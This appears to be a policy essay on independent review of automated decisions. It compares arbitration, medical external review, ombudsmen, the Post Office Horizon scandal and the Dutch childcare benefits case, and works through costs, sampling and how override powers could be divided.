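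Suppose a list has five arbitrators who would award a customer 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of her claim, and each side can strike two. The firm strikes the two most generous. A customer who knows the arbitrators strikes the two least generous, which leaves the one who would award 40%. A customer who knows nothing about them and strikes two of the remaining three at random gets 30% on average. The real data fit the explanation that firms benefit from knowing more about the arbitrators. Firms had a bigger advantage when they had been through arbitration more often, and a smaller one when the customer's lawyer specialised in it.

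Arbitrators also compete for work, since they earn nothing from a case unless the parties choose them. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to the data and estimated that choosing arbitrators without asking either side would raise awards by $60,000 on average. About 60% of the increase would come from removing the firms' advantage in striking names, and the other 40% from arbitrators no longer having to lean towards the industry to get work. Even a well-informed customer can't avoid that lean by striking names, because everybody on the list has it.

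The dollar figures depend on the model's assumptions about what arbitrators would award if they didn't need to please anyone. The finding that industry-friendly arbitrators get more cases comes directly from the records, so it is more reliable.

In this model, doubling the arbitrators' pay would lower awards by about $45,000, because they would have more to lose by upsetting firms. Higher pay was part of a package that worked in Gujarat, but the factories there couldn't choose their auditors. Paying reviewers more is therefore safe only if the deployer can't take the work away from them.

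Competition between arbitrators works when both sides know the candidates, because each side rejects those who favour the other. A German employer and works council choosing a chair for their conciliation board come much closer to meeting this condition than an insurer and a patient do.

### How insurers and employers get their medical reviewers

American rules on external medical review mostly prevent insurers and patients from choosing who reviews a case. The Code of Federal Regulations bars both from selecting the review organisation and requires states to have it assigned at random or by another impartial method, such as rotation. Iowa's insurance commissioner assigns cases by rotation (Iowa Legislature, 2026). The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Random Selection of IROs by Director* describes assignment by computer. Insurers, their trade associations and associations of health care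 providers may not own a review organisation. The reviewing doctor may not have a significant tie to the insurer, the patient, the patient's own doctor or the maker of the treatment.

Employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves often use a federal process with looser rules. The employer's health plan hires the review organisations. It must have contracts with at least three and rotate cases among them, or use another unbiased method, and it may not reward them for being likely to support denials. (Some insurers can also choose between hiring reviewers in this way and using a process run by the federal health department, according to CMS (2017).)

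In 2010, the government relaxed the requirement that health plans contract with three review organisations, after plans had trouble signing that many. The US Department of Labor's *Guidance on External Review for Group Health Plans and Health Insurance Issuers* (2011) reversed this, citing concerns that a review organisation could become financially dependent on a large plan that used no other. To be safe from enforcement, plans then needed two contracts by January 2012 and three by July.

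Rotation stops a plan from sending an expensive case to its favourite reviewer, but the plan still decides who is in the rotation. Suppose it splits 300 cases a year evenly among three organisations, and one overturns far more denials than the others. The plan can let that organisation's contract lapse and hire another. If review organisations behave like the arbitrators, all of them will lean towards the plans to avoid losing work. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of overturn rates between reviewers whom states assign and those whom employers hire, so nobody can say whether this happens.

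AI may create another kind of dependence. NAIRO (2026), the trade association for review organisations, insists in a position paper that a qualified human make every final decision, but accepts that AI may sort the medical records, match them to guidelines and prepare a first summary. Its principles don't cover who supplies the AI. If an insurer and a reviewer use the same product, both might miss the same line in a patient's chart.

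### The Post Office's mediation scheme

Rotation rules are of little use if the deployer can close the whole scheme, as the UK Post Office did. From 1999 its branches used an accounting system called Horizon. Horizon was not AI, but the Post Office treated its figures as proof. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster who ran the branch repay it, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. It had a strong conflict of interest, since admitting that Horizon made mistakes would have meant returning money and reopening convictions.

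The Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate in 2012, and set up a mediation scheme the following year. The scheme accepted 136 cases, and a Working Group decided which should go to mediation. Sir Anthony Hooper, a retired Court of Appeal judge, chaired the group. Its members were the Post Office, Second Sight and a campaign group for subpostmasters.

In February 2015 Second Sight's investigator Ian Henderson told MPs that the firm still had not received important files it had requested 18 months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office ends working group for IT system investigation*. On 10 March, in *Initial Complaint Review and Mediation Scheme*, the Post Office's general counsel, Jane MacLeod (2015), told Hooper that the Working Group would close immediately and that Second Sight's engagement would end in April. People involved in the scheme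 had expected Second Sight's next report on 11 March.

The Post Office denied suppressing the report and promised to give it to applicants and their advisers. It would now send every remaining case to mediation unless a court had already ruled on it. According to a letter in the files of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, this would be faster and didn't amount to closing the scheme. But the exception excluded people with convictions, who had often lost the most. An MP complained in a letter published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) that MPs would no longer be able to see the report.

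The Post Office announced that it had found no sign that Horizon had malfunctioned. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions. The public inquiry has published part of its findings, but its chair wrote that the rest was "still some months away" (Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

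Second Sight seems not to have been captured, since it criticised the Post Office openly. But even with a retired judge as chair, the Post Office paid the investigators, held the files and could end the arrangement by letter, so it didn't need to win them over.

### The Dutch courts

Dutch judges had far more protection than Hooper, since the tax authority couldn't dismiss them or cut their pay. They still upheld its demands against parents for years in the childcare benefits scandal. The authority had used an algorithm to help choose whom to check, and then applied an all-or-nothing rule to parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare cost.

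Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which the benefit covered €9,000 and the mother owed €1,000. If she could prove she had paid €800 of her share but no more, she had to repay the whole €9,000. If the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing payment, she would have repaid about €180.

The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate approach. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individual citizens. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had followed the all-or-nothing rule for too long.

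This was mainly deference. The judges thought parliament had wanted strict rules, and lower courts largely followed the Council of State. The tax authority also contributed by not always giving the courts complete files. More secure jobs or a separate budget for the judges would have solved neither problem.

### India's appeal committees

India has the opposite problem, because its appeal committees have strong powers but weak protection from the government. Since 2023, people unhappy with how a social media platform handled their complaint have been able to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. The committees aim to decide within 30 days, and their orders are binding on platforms, unlike the decisions of Europe's appeal bodies.

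The central government appoints all three members of each committee. Serving officials chaired the first three committees, and one of these officials led the home ministry's national cybercrime centre. In 2024 the government gave that centre the power to notify platforms of unlawful posts. If Facebook removes a video that mocks a minister, a committee has no reason to protect Facebook, but its members owe their positions to the minister's government.

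The Indian government can reasonably argue that foreign companies shouldn't have the last word on what Indians may post, and that most users can't afford to go to court. These arguments justify an appeal body, but not letting ministers choose its members. The appointments don't prove that the committees have decided any case unfairly, and outsiders would need to read the reasoned decisions to find out. But the appointments do show that a body can be independent of the deployer and still depend on someone else with a stake in the decision. Medicare's WISeR programme has a similar weakness, since the US government saves money when its contractors refuse to approve treatment.

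### Expertise and accountability

One objection to strict independence is that it excludes the people who know most. For example, many people who understand an insurer's claims software have worked for an insurer or its supplier, and barring them all would leave reviewers who are impartial but easy to mislead. But industry experience can also bias reviewers. Egan and colleagues cite earlier research on securities arbitration, which found that arbitrators with industry experience tended to make lower awards.

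One way around this is Gujarat's approach, which kept the same auditors but changed who assigned and paid them. A review body could employ former insurance staff, as long as insurers couldn't choose which of them heard a case and someone else rechecked the reviewers' decisions. It could also let industry experts advise without voting. Duflo and colleagues suggest rotating auditors less often where they need time to learn a client's books, and the same would apply to reviewers of a complicated algorithm.

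The other objection is that somebody has to be able to remove a reviewer who is lazy or incompetent, and that a reviewer who doesn't have to pay for extra care may be too generous with it. But reviewers can be held accountable without giving the deployer power over them. They can serve fixed terms and be dismissed only for misconduct, and only by someone other than the deployer. They can publish their reasons, and the council can ask a court to overturn a ruling that breaks the law. These safeguards aren't perfect, since the Dutch judges published their reasons and still took years to change course.

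### Checking two existing bodies

The review organisations that American employers hire and Appeals Centre Europe, which hears complaints about social media platforms, both depend largely on fees from the companies whose decisions they review, but they have different weaknesses.

| Question | Medical reviewers hired by an employer's plan | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses it? | The plan signs and ends the contracts | Ireland's media regulator certifies it and can withdraw the certificate |
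| Who pays? | The plan | Mainly the platforms, through case fees |
| Who picks the reviewer for a case? | Normally rotation among at least three organisations | The user picks the appeal body |
| Who controls the record? | The plan, but it may lose if it withholds the file | The platform, which often sends nothing |
| Can reviewers work for the companies later? | The federal process sets no waiting period | Article 21 sets no waiting period |
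| Does it publish its results? | It has no general duty to do so | Yes, in regular reports |

European users choose their appeal body, so a body that wants more cases has a reason to favour them, much as American arbitrators have a reason to favour firms. Appeals Centre Europe's results don't suggest a strong lean, since it sided with the platform in most of the account suspensions it could examine. Making it more independent of the platforms would help little while they withhold evidence from it. Medical reviewers for an employer's plan do get the file, and the most useful change for them would be to have a public official, rather than the plan, choose which organisations are in the rotation.

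## Cost, speed and the people who never appeal

Even a fully independent outside reviewer could be useless to Ines if it took a year to decide, because she would spend that year on 8 hours of care. A reviewer that waited for people to apply would also miss the 288 clients who lost hours to the deduction and didn't complain.

### What a decision costs and how long it takes

Meta's Oversight Board costs roughly 300 times as much per decision as the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service. The Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) puts the cost of resolving a case at £1,174. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 65 decisions in 2024. Meta committed that year to give the board at least $30 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. At 65 decisions a year, that is about $460,000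 per decision.

The table adds a public tribunal, the part of the UK's First-tier Tribunal that hears appeals about welfare benefits. Its figures are approximate.

| Body and period | Cost per case and who pays | Time to a decision | Yearly volume | Does the challenged decision stand meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service, year to March 2026 | £1,174, mostly from firms; free to customers who come directly | 46% within three months, 77% within six | 214,872 new cases, 224,261 resolved | Yes |
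| US external medical review, standard, 2024 | No national figure; the insurer pays, and some states charge the patient up to $25 | 45 days at most | At least 5,881 from federal marketplace plans, including urgent cases | Usually |
| US external medical review, urgent, 2024 | As above | 72 hours at most | Included above | Usually, but only for days |
| Article 21 bodies (Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026) | Platforms pay a fee; free to users | 65 days on average | Over 24,000 disputes, over 10,200 decisions | Yes, and often afterwards |
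| Oversight Board, 2024 | About $460,000, from Meta through a trust | Usually months; up to 30 days if expedited | 558,235 appeals, 65 decisions | Yes, unless Meta reverses it first |
| UK benefits tribunal, mid-2020s | Taxpayers pay; free to the claimant | Often more than six months | Over 100,000 appeals | Usually |

In every row of the table, the deployer's decision normally stands while the case is open, so a deployer that saves money by refusing someone keeps saving it during that time. Urgent medical review limits this best because it has a legal deadline of three days and a narrow medical question to answer.

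The Financial Ombudsman Service's timings exclude complaints about car loan commission, which have waited longest. At the end of March 2026, the Service had 157,990 unresolved cases and could not proceed with 92,956 of them, mostly car loan complaints held up by legal and regulatory uncertainty. Its cost per case was about 14% above target, mainly because it closed far fewer cases than planned.

The Oversight Board's cost per decision understates its value, because much of its work concerns rules that affect everyone. On its recommendation, Meta now lets many first-time offenders avoid a strike on their account by completing a short exercise. In three months of 2025, nearly 3 million people started one. Even so, the Board may have to cut its costs. Meta's latest contribution, which extends the Board's funding through 2028, is $13 million. According to Quartz (2026), the Board told reporters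 that it was discussing its future with Meta.

Who pays also affects how deployers behave. The Financial Ombudsman Service announced that from April 2026 a British firm pays £680 for each case, plus a share of an £86 million levy. A firm would therefore save money by paying a £300 claim rather than disputing it, even if the customer's case was weak. Under rules from April 2025, banks get their first three complaints each year free, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. The fee offsets some of the firm's conflict of interest, but only when customers complain.

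### From 85 million denials to 5,881 reviews

Very few people reach an outside reviewer. The clearest figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own health insurance.

| Stage in 2024 | Claims | Per million denied |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer denied an in-network claim | About 85 million | 1,000,000 |
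| Patient appealed to the insurer | At least 262,982 | 3,094 |
| Insurer upheld its denial | 165,863 | 1,951 |
| Patient went to external review | At least 5,881 | 69 |

Patients appealed fewer than 1% of denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those they reconsidered. The published totals give 63%, perhaps because the government withholds small counts. About 4% of the upheld denials then went to external review. The withheld counts also make it impossible to calculate how often the external reviewers agreed with the insurer.

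Most of the 85 million denials were probably not medical disputes. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, for 25%, and said the plan excluded the service for 13%. Only 5% of the reasons were about medical necessity, which is the sort of question external reviewers decide. If 5% of denials were of this kind, there were about 4.25 million, and roughly one in 700 reached an external reviewer. This estimate is crude because insurers could report several reasons for one claim and 36% of the reasons were "other".

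These patients had also already been treated, and the dispute was about the bill. That may be one reason they appealed much less often than people in Medicare Advantage, who challenged 11.5% of refusals of advance approval. A refusal before treatment can stop the treatment, and the patient's doctor also has a reason to fight it.

### What keeps people from appealing

Many people don't know they can appeal to anyone other than their insurer. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that 40% of insured adults thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Another 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was lowest among people with marketplace plans, at 34%, compared with 45% in Medicaid and 58% in Medicare. In a survey published in 2024 by the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, the most common reason people gave for not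 challenging a billing error was that they weren't sure they had the right to. Younger people and those on low incomes were especially likely to give this reason.

But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because far more than 1% of people know their rights. Appealing takes time, and a patient may sensibly decide that a $150 bill isn't worth an afternoon on the phone. An insurer that wrongly refused a million such claims would still keep $150 million. Others have a lot at stake but are too ill to appeal or can't write a letter in the right language. Ines needs help to get dressed, so she would probably need help to gather medical evidence too.

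Paid representatives could fill this gap, but they also bring weak cases. In 2024–25, claims companies and other professional representatives brought half of the Financial Ombudsman Service's new cases. Customers or their representatives withdrew or abandoned almost half of the complaints about unaffordable lending, most of which came through representatives. From April 2025 the service charged representatives £250 per case after the first ten each year, and their cases fell from 152,772 to 51,253. Some of the fall happened because the regulator was preparing a separate compensation scheme for car loans. The charge probably deterred many hopeless complaints, and the service reports fewer abandoned ones. It may also have deterred representatives from bringing good complaints for people who would never have complained themselves, but the totals don't show how many.

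### When a complaint takes minutes to write

A chatbot can now do some of a representative's work for free, such as telling someone which body to approach or turning a muddled account into a clear letter. Harris (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service's chief operating officer, describes this in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* as a real help to vulnerable people and those with language difficulties. Harris reports that in a small sample, up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to be written largely by AI.

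The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has seen a sharper change. The Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 3,490 complaints, up 54% from 2,264 the year before, and attributes the rise partly to people learning about the office from AI tools. Complaints outside the Ombudsman's mandate, which often had nothing to do with the EU administration, rose by 62%. But complaints within the mandate also rose, by 42% from 875 to 1,241, and the office opened 19% more inquiries. AI therefore seems to have led some people to make legitimate complaints they would not otherwise have made, and to have sent a larger number of people to the wrong place.

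Data protection regulators are under similar strain. Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, and the Supervisor linked the increase to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). Most of the complaints were inadmissible. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office received more than 42,000 complaints in a year and expects 55,000 in 2026, according to Davies's *The ICO is swamped*. The office has acknowledged that it is struggling with the volume, and Davies suggests creating a separate data protection ombudsman. It is unclear how much of the British increase is due to AI.

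The Financial Ombudsman Service received 30% fewer cases in 2025–26, even as more customers used chatbots, because changes in fees and regulation had a bigger effect. But each case can take longer. Harris describes professional representatives answering a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, and caseworkers having to check laws and past rulings that an AI invented. More customers also asked for an ombudsman's decision after an investigator's first answer. The service doesn't attribute this to AI, though chatbots make it easier to reject the first answer because they can write the reply.

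Some of the load is cheap to remove. In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering emailed complaints and began directing people to an online form that takes them through the basic requirements. The share of complaints outside its mandate fell from about 67% to 47% in the last two months of the year. Two months is a short trial, and a form may put off people who are uncomfortable online, but this is a large improvement for little money.

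AI is unlikely to make appeals a complete check on automated decisions. If it helped people challenge ten times as many marketplace denials, insurers would have to reconsider about 2.6 million claims instead of 263,000. About 97% of denials would still go unchallenged.

### Whether appeal bodies may use AI

Appeal bodies could use AI to keep up, and several have started. All of them say that humans still make the decisions.

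- The Financial Ombudsman Service has given all its staff an AI assistant for everyday work, but doesn't let AI decide cases.
- The European Ombudsman is testing a language model that can improve drafts, research law and summarise long documents. Staff may not use it to judge whether a complaint is admissible, set priorities, recommend an outcome or make a decision.
- The Ombuds Group, which handles British complaints about rail travel, furniture and other services, has adopted a tool that helps with evidence and consistency. A named member of staff must approve everything it produces, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Ombuds Group adopts Ctrl AI for dispute resolution* (2026).

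EU law doesn't forbid any of this. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if courts use it to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The same rule covers systems used by other dispute bodies if their rulings have legal effects. It may therefore exclude systems used by Europe's appeal bodies for social media, whose rulings are advisory. The requirements for high-risk systems of this kind start in December 2027 and don't apply to purely administrative uses.

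Helping and deciding are harder to separate than these policies suggest. If an AI summary of Ines's file leaves out her doctor's letter, a caseworker who reads only the summary will decide her case without it. Insurers also say that a human approves every refusal, and an appeal body that doubts them should be able to prove that its own approvals reflect independent judgment. In some cases, it could give a second caseworker the full file without the summary and count how often the decision changes.

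The European Ombudsman uses a model developed by the European Commission, which was the subject of 60% of the inquiries the Ombudsman opened in 2025. A written agreement prevents Commission staff from seeing the Ombudsman's files without authorisation. That addresses confidentiality but leaves a question about independence, and an appeal body should be cautious about taking its tools from the organisation it most often investigates.

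There is a reasonable case for giving AI more authority to decide in the affected person's favour. An appeal body could let software grant simple appeals automatically, for example where a missing document has since arrived, and send every other case to a human. The deployer could ask for a human decision if it disagreed. If the software wrongly granted an appeal, the deployer would lose money or time, which it can usually bear more easily than a patient can bear losing treatment.

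### Protecting people while they wait

An interim measure protects the affected person, or pauses the system, until somebody decides the case. American welfare law has used such measures for decades. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. Under Medicaid rules, someone who requests a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep the existing service until the ruling. Private health insurers must continue to cover ongoing treatment while the patient appeals to the insurer.

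If Ines had this protection and her appeal took 26 weeks, she would keep six hours a week that she would otherwise lose, or 156 hours in total. The council would also have a new reason to send her file promptly, because it would be paying for the delay.

If care continues during an appeal, all 300 clients who lost three hours a week could use a chatbot to appeal just to postpone the cut. A six-month delay would require the council to provide 23,400 extra hours of care. A reviewer could limit this by screening each case quickly and ending the protection for hopeless ones. Medicaid also lets states recover the cost of continued care from people who lose, but that may deter someone with little money from making a good appeal. A first-time applicant has no existing service to continue, so a reviewer would have to order provisional care on much less evidence.

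### A second look that nobody has to request

Interim measures still depend on somebody appealing, and the people a decision harms most may be the least able to contest it. The law could therefore send the most serious cases to an outside reviewer automatically. England and Wales do this for people detained in hospital under the Mental Health Act 1983. If a patient doesn't apply to a tribunal, the hospital's managers must eventually refer the case.

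Ines's council could refer every cut of six hours a week or more for review. Suppose there are 100 such cuts a year and each review costs £1,174, as at the Financial Ombudsman Service, for a total of £117,400. If care costs £25 an hour, six hours a week is worth £7,800 a year. The reviews would restore care worth as much as they cost if about 15 of the 100 cuts were wrong. At a threshold of one hour, the same review would rarely be worth the money.

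Any threshold gives the council a reason to stay just below it, for example by cutting three hours now and three more next year, so the rule should count cuts over a longer period. The reviewer must also speak to the person affected. According to Ines's file, she climbs stairs, so somebody who read only the file would approve the cut.

### What 400 random decisions reveal

Checking every decision is too expensive for a system that makes millions of them, but an outside body can estimate the error rate from a small random sample. If it reviews *n* decisions and finds that a share *p* are wrong, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a sample of 400, the margin is widest when half the decisions are wrong, at 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or 4.9 percentage points. If 10% are wrong, it is 2.9 points.

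The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. A correction for small totals reduces the margin of error from 4.9 points to 4.6 if the deployer made 4,000 decisions, and makes no noticeable difference if it made 85 million. At £1,174 each, 400 reviews would cost about £470,000, which is a lot for one council but very little for a national insurer.

Sampling also covers people who never appeal. Nobody had reviewed the 82% of Medicare Advantage's nursing-facility denials that patients didn't appeal, so based on appeal data alone, anywhere from 17% to 99% of all denials could have been wrong. If an outside body drew 400 of the unappealed denials at random and found 52 (13%) wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong would be between about 25% and 30%, assuming the insurers had decided the appealed cases correctly.

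The result is reliable only if the cases are chosen and checked well. The outside body needs the complete list of decisions and has to pick the cases itself. If reviewers often disagree, the measured error rate reflects their disagreement as much as actual errors. The sample can also miss problems that affect few people. A group that receives 5% of the decisions would supply about 20 of the 400 cases, too few to estimate its error rate to within 20 points, so the body would have to draw extra cases from that group. If one decision in 1,000 is disastrous, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains none.

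America's food assistance programme, SNAP, already checks refusals in roughly this way. States review random samples of cases they refused or closed, including those nobody appealed, and federal officials repeat some of the reviews. But states' financial penalties depend only on errors in the benefits they pay, so a state with a high rate of wrongful refusals has to explain it but isn't fined for it.

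Sampling does very little for an individual. If a deployer makes 100,000 decisions and 13% of a sample of 400 are wrong, it can correct those 52, but about 12,950 other people have a wrong decision and the sample doesn't identify them. Somebody would have to order the deployer to search for them, or to reopen every case of the kind that went wrong. The 13% wouldn't settle Ines's own appeal either, because she could be among the other 87%, so somebody would still have to find out whether she can climb the stairs.

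## Dividing override powers among several bodies

Ines needs someone to find out whether she can climb stairs, and perhaps someone else to examine the deduction in the formula. Either reviewer could make a mistake. If a reviewer awards 14 hours of care to a client who manages well on 8, that uses up care another client needed. One way to choose who should hold the override power is therefore to compare the losses each candidate would cause through wrong decisions left standing, right decisions reversed, harm while people wait, and the cost of running the review.

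### A worked comparison

Suppose 1,000 people contest their denials, 400 of which are wrong. (All the figures are invented.) In-house review takes 7 days, costs £50 a case, corrects 50% of the wrong denials and wrongly reverses 2% of the right ones. External review takes 60 days, costs £600 a case, corrects 90% and wrongly reverses 6%. Each wrongful reversal costs £2,000, and each day of waiting costs a wrongly denied person £10. *L* is the cost of a wrong denial that survives the review.

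| Loss | In-house review | External review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials left standing | 400 × 50% = 200, costing 200*L* | 400 × 10% = 40, costing 40*L* |
| Right denials wrongly reversed | 600 × 2% × £2,000 = £24,000 | 600 × 6% × £2,000 = £72,000 |
| Delay | 400 × 7 × £10 = £28,000 | 400 × 60 × £10 = £240,000 |
| Running cost | 1,000 × £50 = £50,000 | 1,000 × £600 = £600,000 |
| Total | £102,000 + 200*L* | £912,000 + 40*L* |

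External review costs £810,000 more and leaves 160 fewer wrong denials, so it is better only if *L* is more than about £5,060 (£810,000 ÷ 160). Ines's missing care is worth £7,800 a year, so her case would justify external review, but a dispute over a £150 bill would not.

Each day cut from the external review lowers the threshold by £25. The threshold is about £4,310 for a 30-day review and £3,740 for a 7-day review. An instant review would still have a threshold of about £3,560, because most of the extra cost is the £600 fee. Halving the fee lowers the threshold by £1,875, compared with £750 for halving the wait.

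The error rate matters even more. If only 100 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, the threshold would rise to about £16,900, because the external reviewer would spend most of its time confirming correct decisions. A deployer that wants to avoid external review can therefore legitimately weaken the case for it by making fewer mistakes.

The two kinds of review can also work in sequence. In-house staff correct 200 wrong denials in a week, and the 788 people still denied then go to the external reviewer. If the external reviewer again finds 90% of the errors, the total loss is about £765,000 + 20*L*. This is lower than the loss from external review alone for any value of *L*, and lower than the loss from in-house review alone when *L* is above about £3,690. However, the errors that in-house staff miss may be harder to find, so the 90% figure could be too high.

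A bigger problem is that people give up between the two stages. If only about 4% continued to the second stage, as on HealthCare.gov, it would correct about 7 of the 200 wrong denials left by the first. Medicare Advantage avoids this by sending upheld denials to the second stage automatically.

A deployer shouldn't choose the figures, because it pays for the review and for wrongful reversals, while the affected person bears *L* and the harm from delay. In-house review will nearly always look better on the deployer's own accounts. Somebody else has to put a value on *L* and have a random sample of each reviewer's cases decided again to measure how many errors it misses.

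The example also treats the number of wrong denials as fixed at 400, although the prospect of review may change it. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal improves first decisions, and does so at little cost if decision-makers can predict which decisions would be appealed. But the threat is weak where hardly anyone appeals, and staff who expect someone else to catch their mistakes might take less care.

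### Rights for individuals

Legal scholars disagree about whether to focus on individual decisions or the system behind them. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in 2008 that people need stronger procedural rights when government computers make decisions about them. She said agencies should record the facts and rules behind each decision, and officials who hear appeals should have to explain any reliance on the computer. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes the failures that prompted such proposals. Programmers had put mistaken rules into benefit systems, and people lost payments without an explanation or any record that could help them find one.

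Citron argues that courts will allow too little scrutiny of software if they count only the benefit to the claimant. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit in avoiding errors. If an expert charged £30,000 to examine the formula that set Ines's budget, a court might refuse to allow it, because the deduction costs her only £3,900 a year. But once the expert has found the fault, the council can correct it for all 300 clients at little further cost, and their missing care is worth £1.17 million a year.

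*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. It classifies such rights by whether they use precise rules or open standards, and by whether they cover only procedure or also what the person is entitled to. The EU's GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but sets no test for deciding who is right. American law on credit card bills is much more specific. It sets deadlines for the card company to investigate a disputed charge and stops it from collecting the money in the meantime. Ines would get more from a right like the one for credit card bills.

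Letting the affected person start the review makes economic sense. Shavell (1995) explains in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that people often know when a decision about them is wrong, so a reviewer can find many errors by looking at only a few cases. This works if people with good cases are more likely to appeal than people with bad ones. *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* questions whether only legitimate appeals get brought. The main weakness of relying on individual rights is that many people with good cases never appeal.

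### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2020) takes that objection further, arguing that adding human review can increase the total number of errors. Differences between American federal judges' sentences grew sharply after 2005, when the judges became free to depart from sentencing guidelines that used to bind them, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Research on probation officers found that their overrides made a risk score less accurate. Huq also expects that wealth and education will influence who appeals, and that some appellants will win cases they should have lost.

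Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", at least from public bodies, the focus of the article. A shorter version of the argument, Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, recommends enforcing this right through a mandatory audit or an ombudsman. Its example is MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan adopted in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. The algorithm alone tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those tags were false. When humans worked with the system, about 44% were false, which the essay calls not much better than a coin flip.

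That comparison is unfair to the humans. If 5% of claims were fraudulent, 95% of accusations made by coin toss would be false. Human involvement in Michigan was associated with a false accusation rate about half as high, although the humans may have handled different claims.

Most research on overrides also concerns predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, where a human may know little that the algorithm doesn't. Ines's appeal, by contrast, is about a fact that a reviewer can check by visiting her. Auditors could find the algorithm well calibrated across thousands of clients without correcting the wrong tick in her file.

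Solove and Matsumi (2024) object on different grounds. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and perhaps never will. Huq agrees that machines shouldn't make morally charged decisions, so the dispute is partly about how many decisions are morally charged. Setting a care budget, for example, involves calculation, but it can also raise the question of whether a frail woman should have to rely on her son. Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument supports having a human decide from the start more than having one check the result.

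### Approval before use

Ben Green shares the doubt about human checkers but draws a different conclusion. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and found that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight would work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

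The criticism still applies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as the default safeguard in American policy, including the White House's national framework and new state laws.

Under Green's proposal, Ines's council would have had to defend the deduction for adult children before anyone lost an hour to it. But approval relies on what people know in advance, and Amsterdam's welfare fraud model showed new biases only in its pilot. A majority may also approve a tool whose errors fall on a minority. And no approval process could have caught the assessor's mistaken tick about the stairs, because the assessor made it after the tool was in use.

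### In-house appeal with a way out

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes combining internal and external review. A private company could run its own appeal unit, separate from the staff who made the decision, as long as people could then go to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Public agencies would face administrative or judicial review based on a full record. Deadlines would be short and public, and a deployer's silence wouldn't count as a refusal. The company couldn't choose which cases the reviewers heard or withhold the records they needed.

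This resembles the two-stage arrangement in the worked example and has the same weakness, that people may give up after the first stage. It also has a subtler one. Abiri's aim is legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to a decision-maker believe it has the right to decide, and a process can earn that belief without correcting many errors. Abiri cites research in China in which the mere forms of law made respondents see government policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. Abiri warns against theatrical review for this reason, but it can be detected only by checking a sample of the review's decisions, not by measuring public acceptance.

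These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different errors. For a council like Ines's, the powers could be divided like this:

| Power | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a plain mistake in one case | The council's own staff, with a short deadline | They are quick and cheap |
| Replace a disputed decision | An external appeal body, with binding force | It gains nothing from leaving an error |
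| Approve a new tool or rule | Elected councillors, after hearing a panel of clients | Somebody accountable has to choose who gets limited care |
| Suspend or change the tool | A regulator | It can examine the formula and everyone it affects |
| Recommend a change in the law | An ombudsman | It can criticise rules that the others must apply |

### Who overrides the overrider

Each further hearing finds fewer errors, so adding checks eventually stops being worth the money, even though an outside body that checks the council's decisions seems to need a check of its own, and so on without end. After both stages of the worked example, 20 wrong denials and about 553 correct ones remain. A full third hearing for all 573 people at £3,000 each would cost £1.7 million and correct at most 20 errors, at about £86,000 per error. Few disputes are worth that much, which is one reason higher courts often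 consider only points of law or choose which appeals to hear.

One body has to have the final say, and its decisions aren't right just because no other body can override them. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in 1953 when he wrote that the US Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final.

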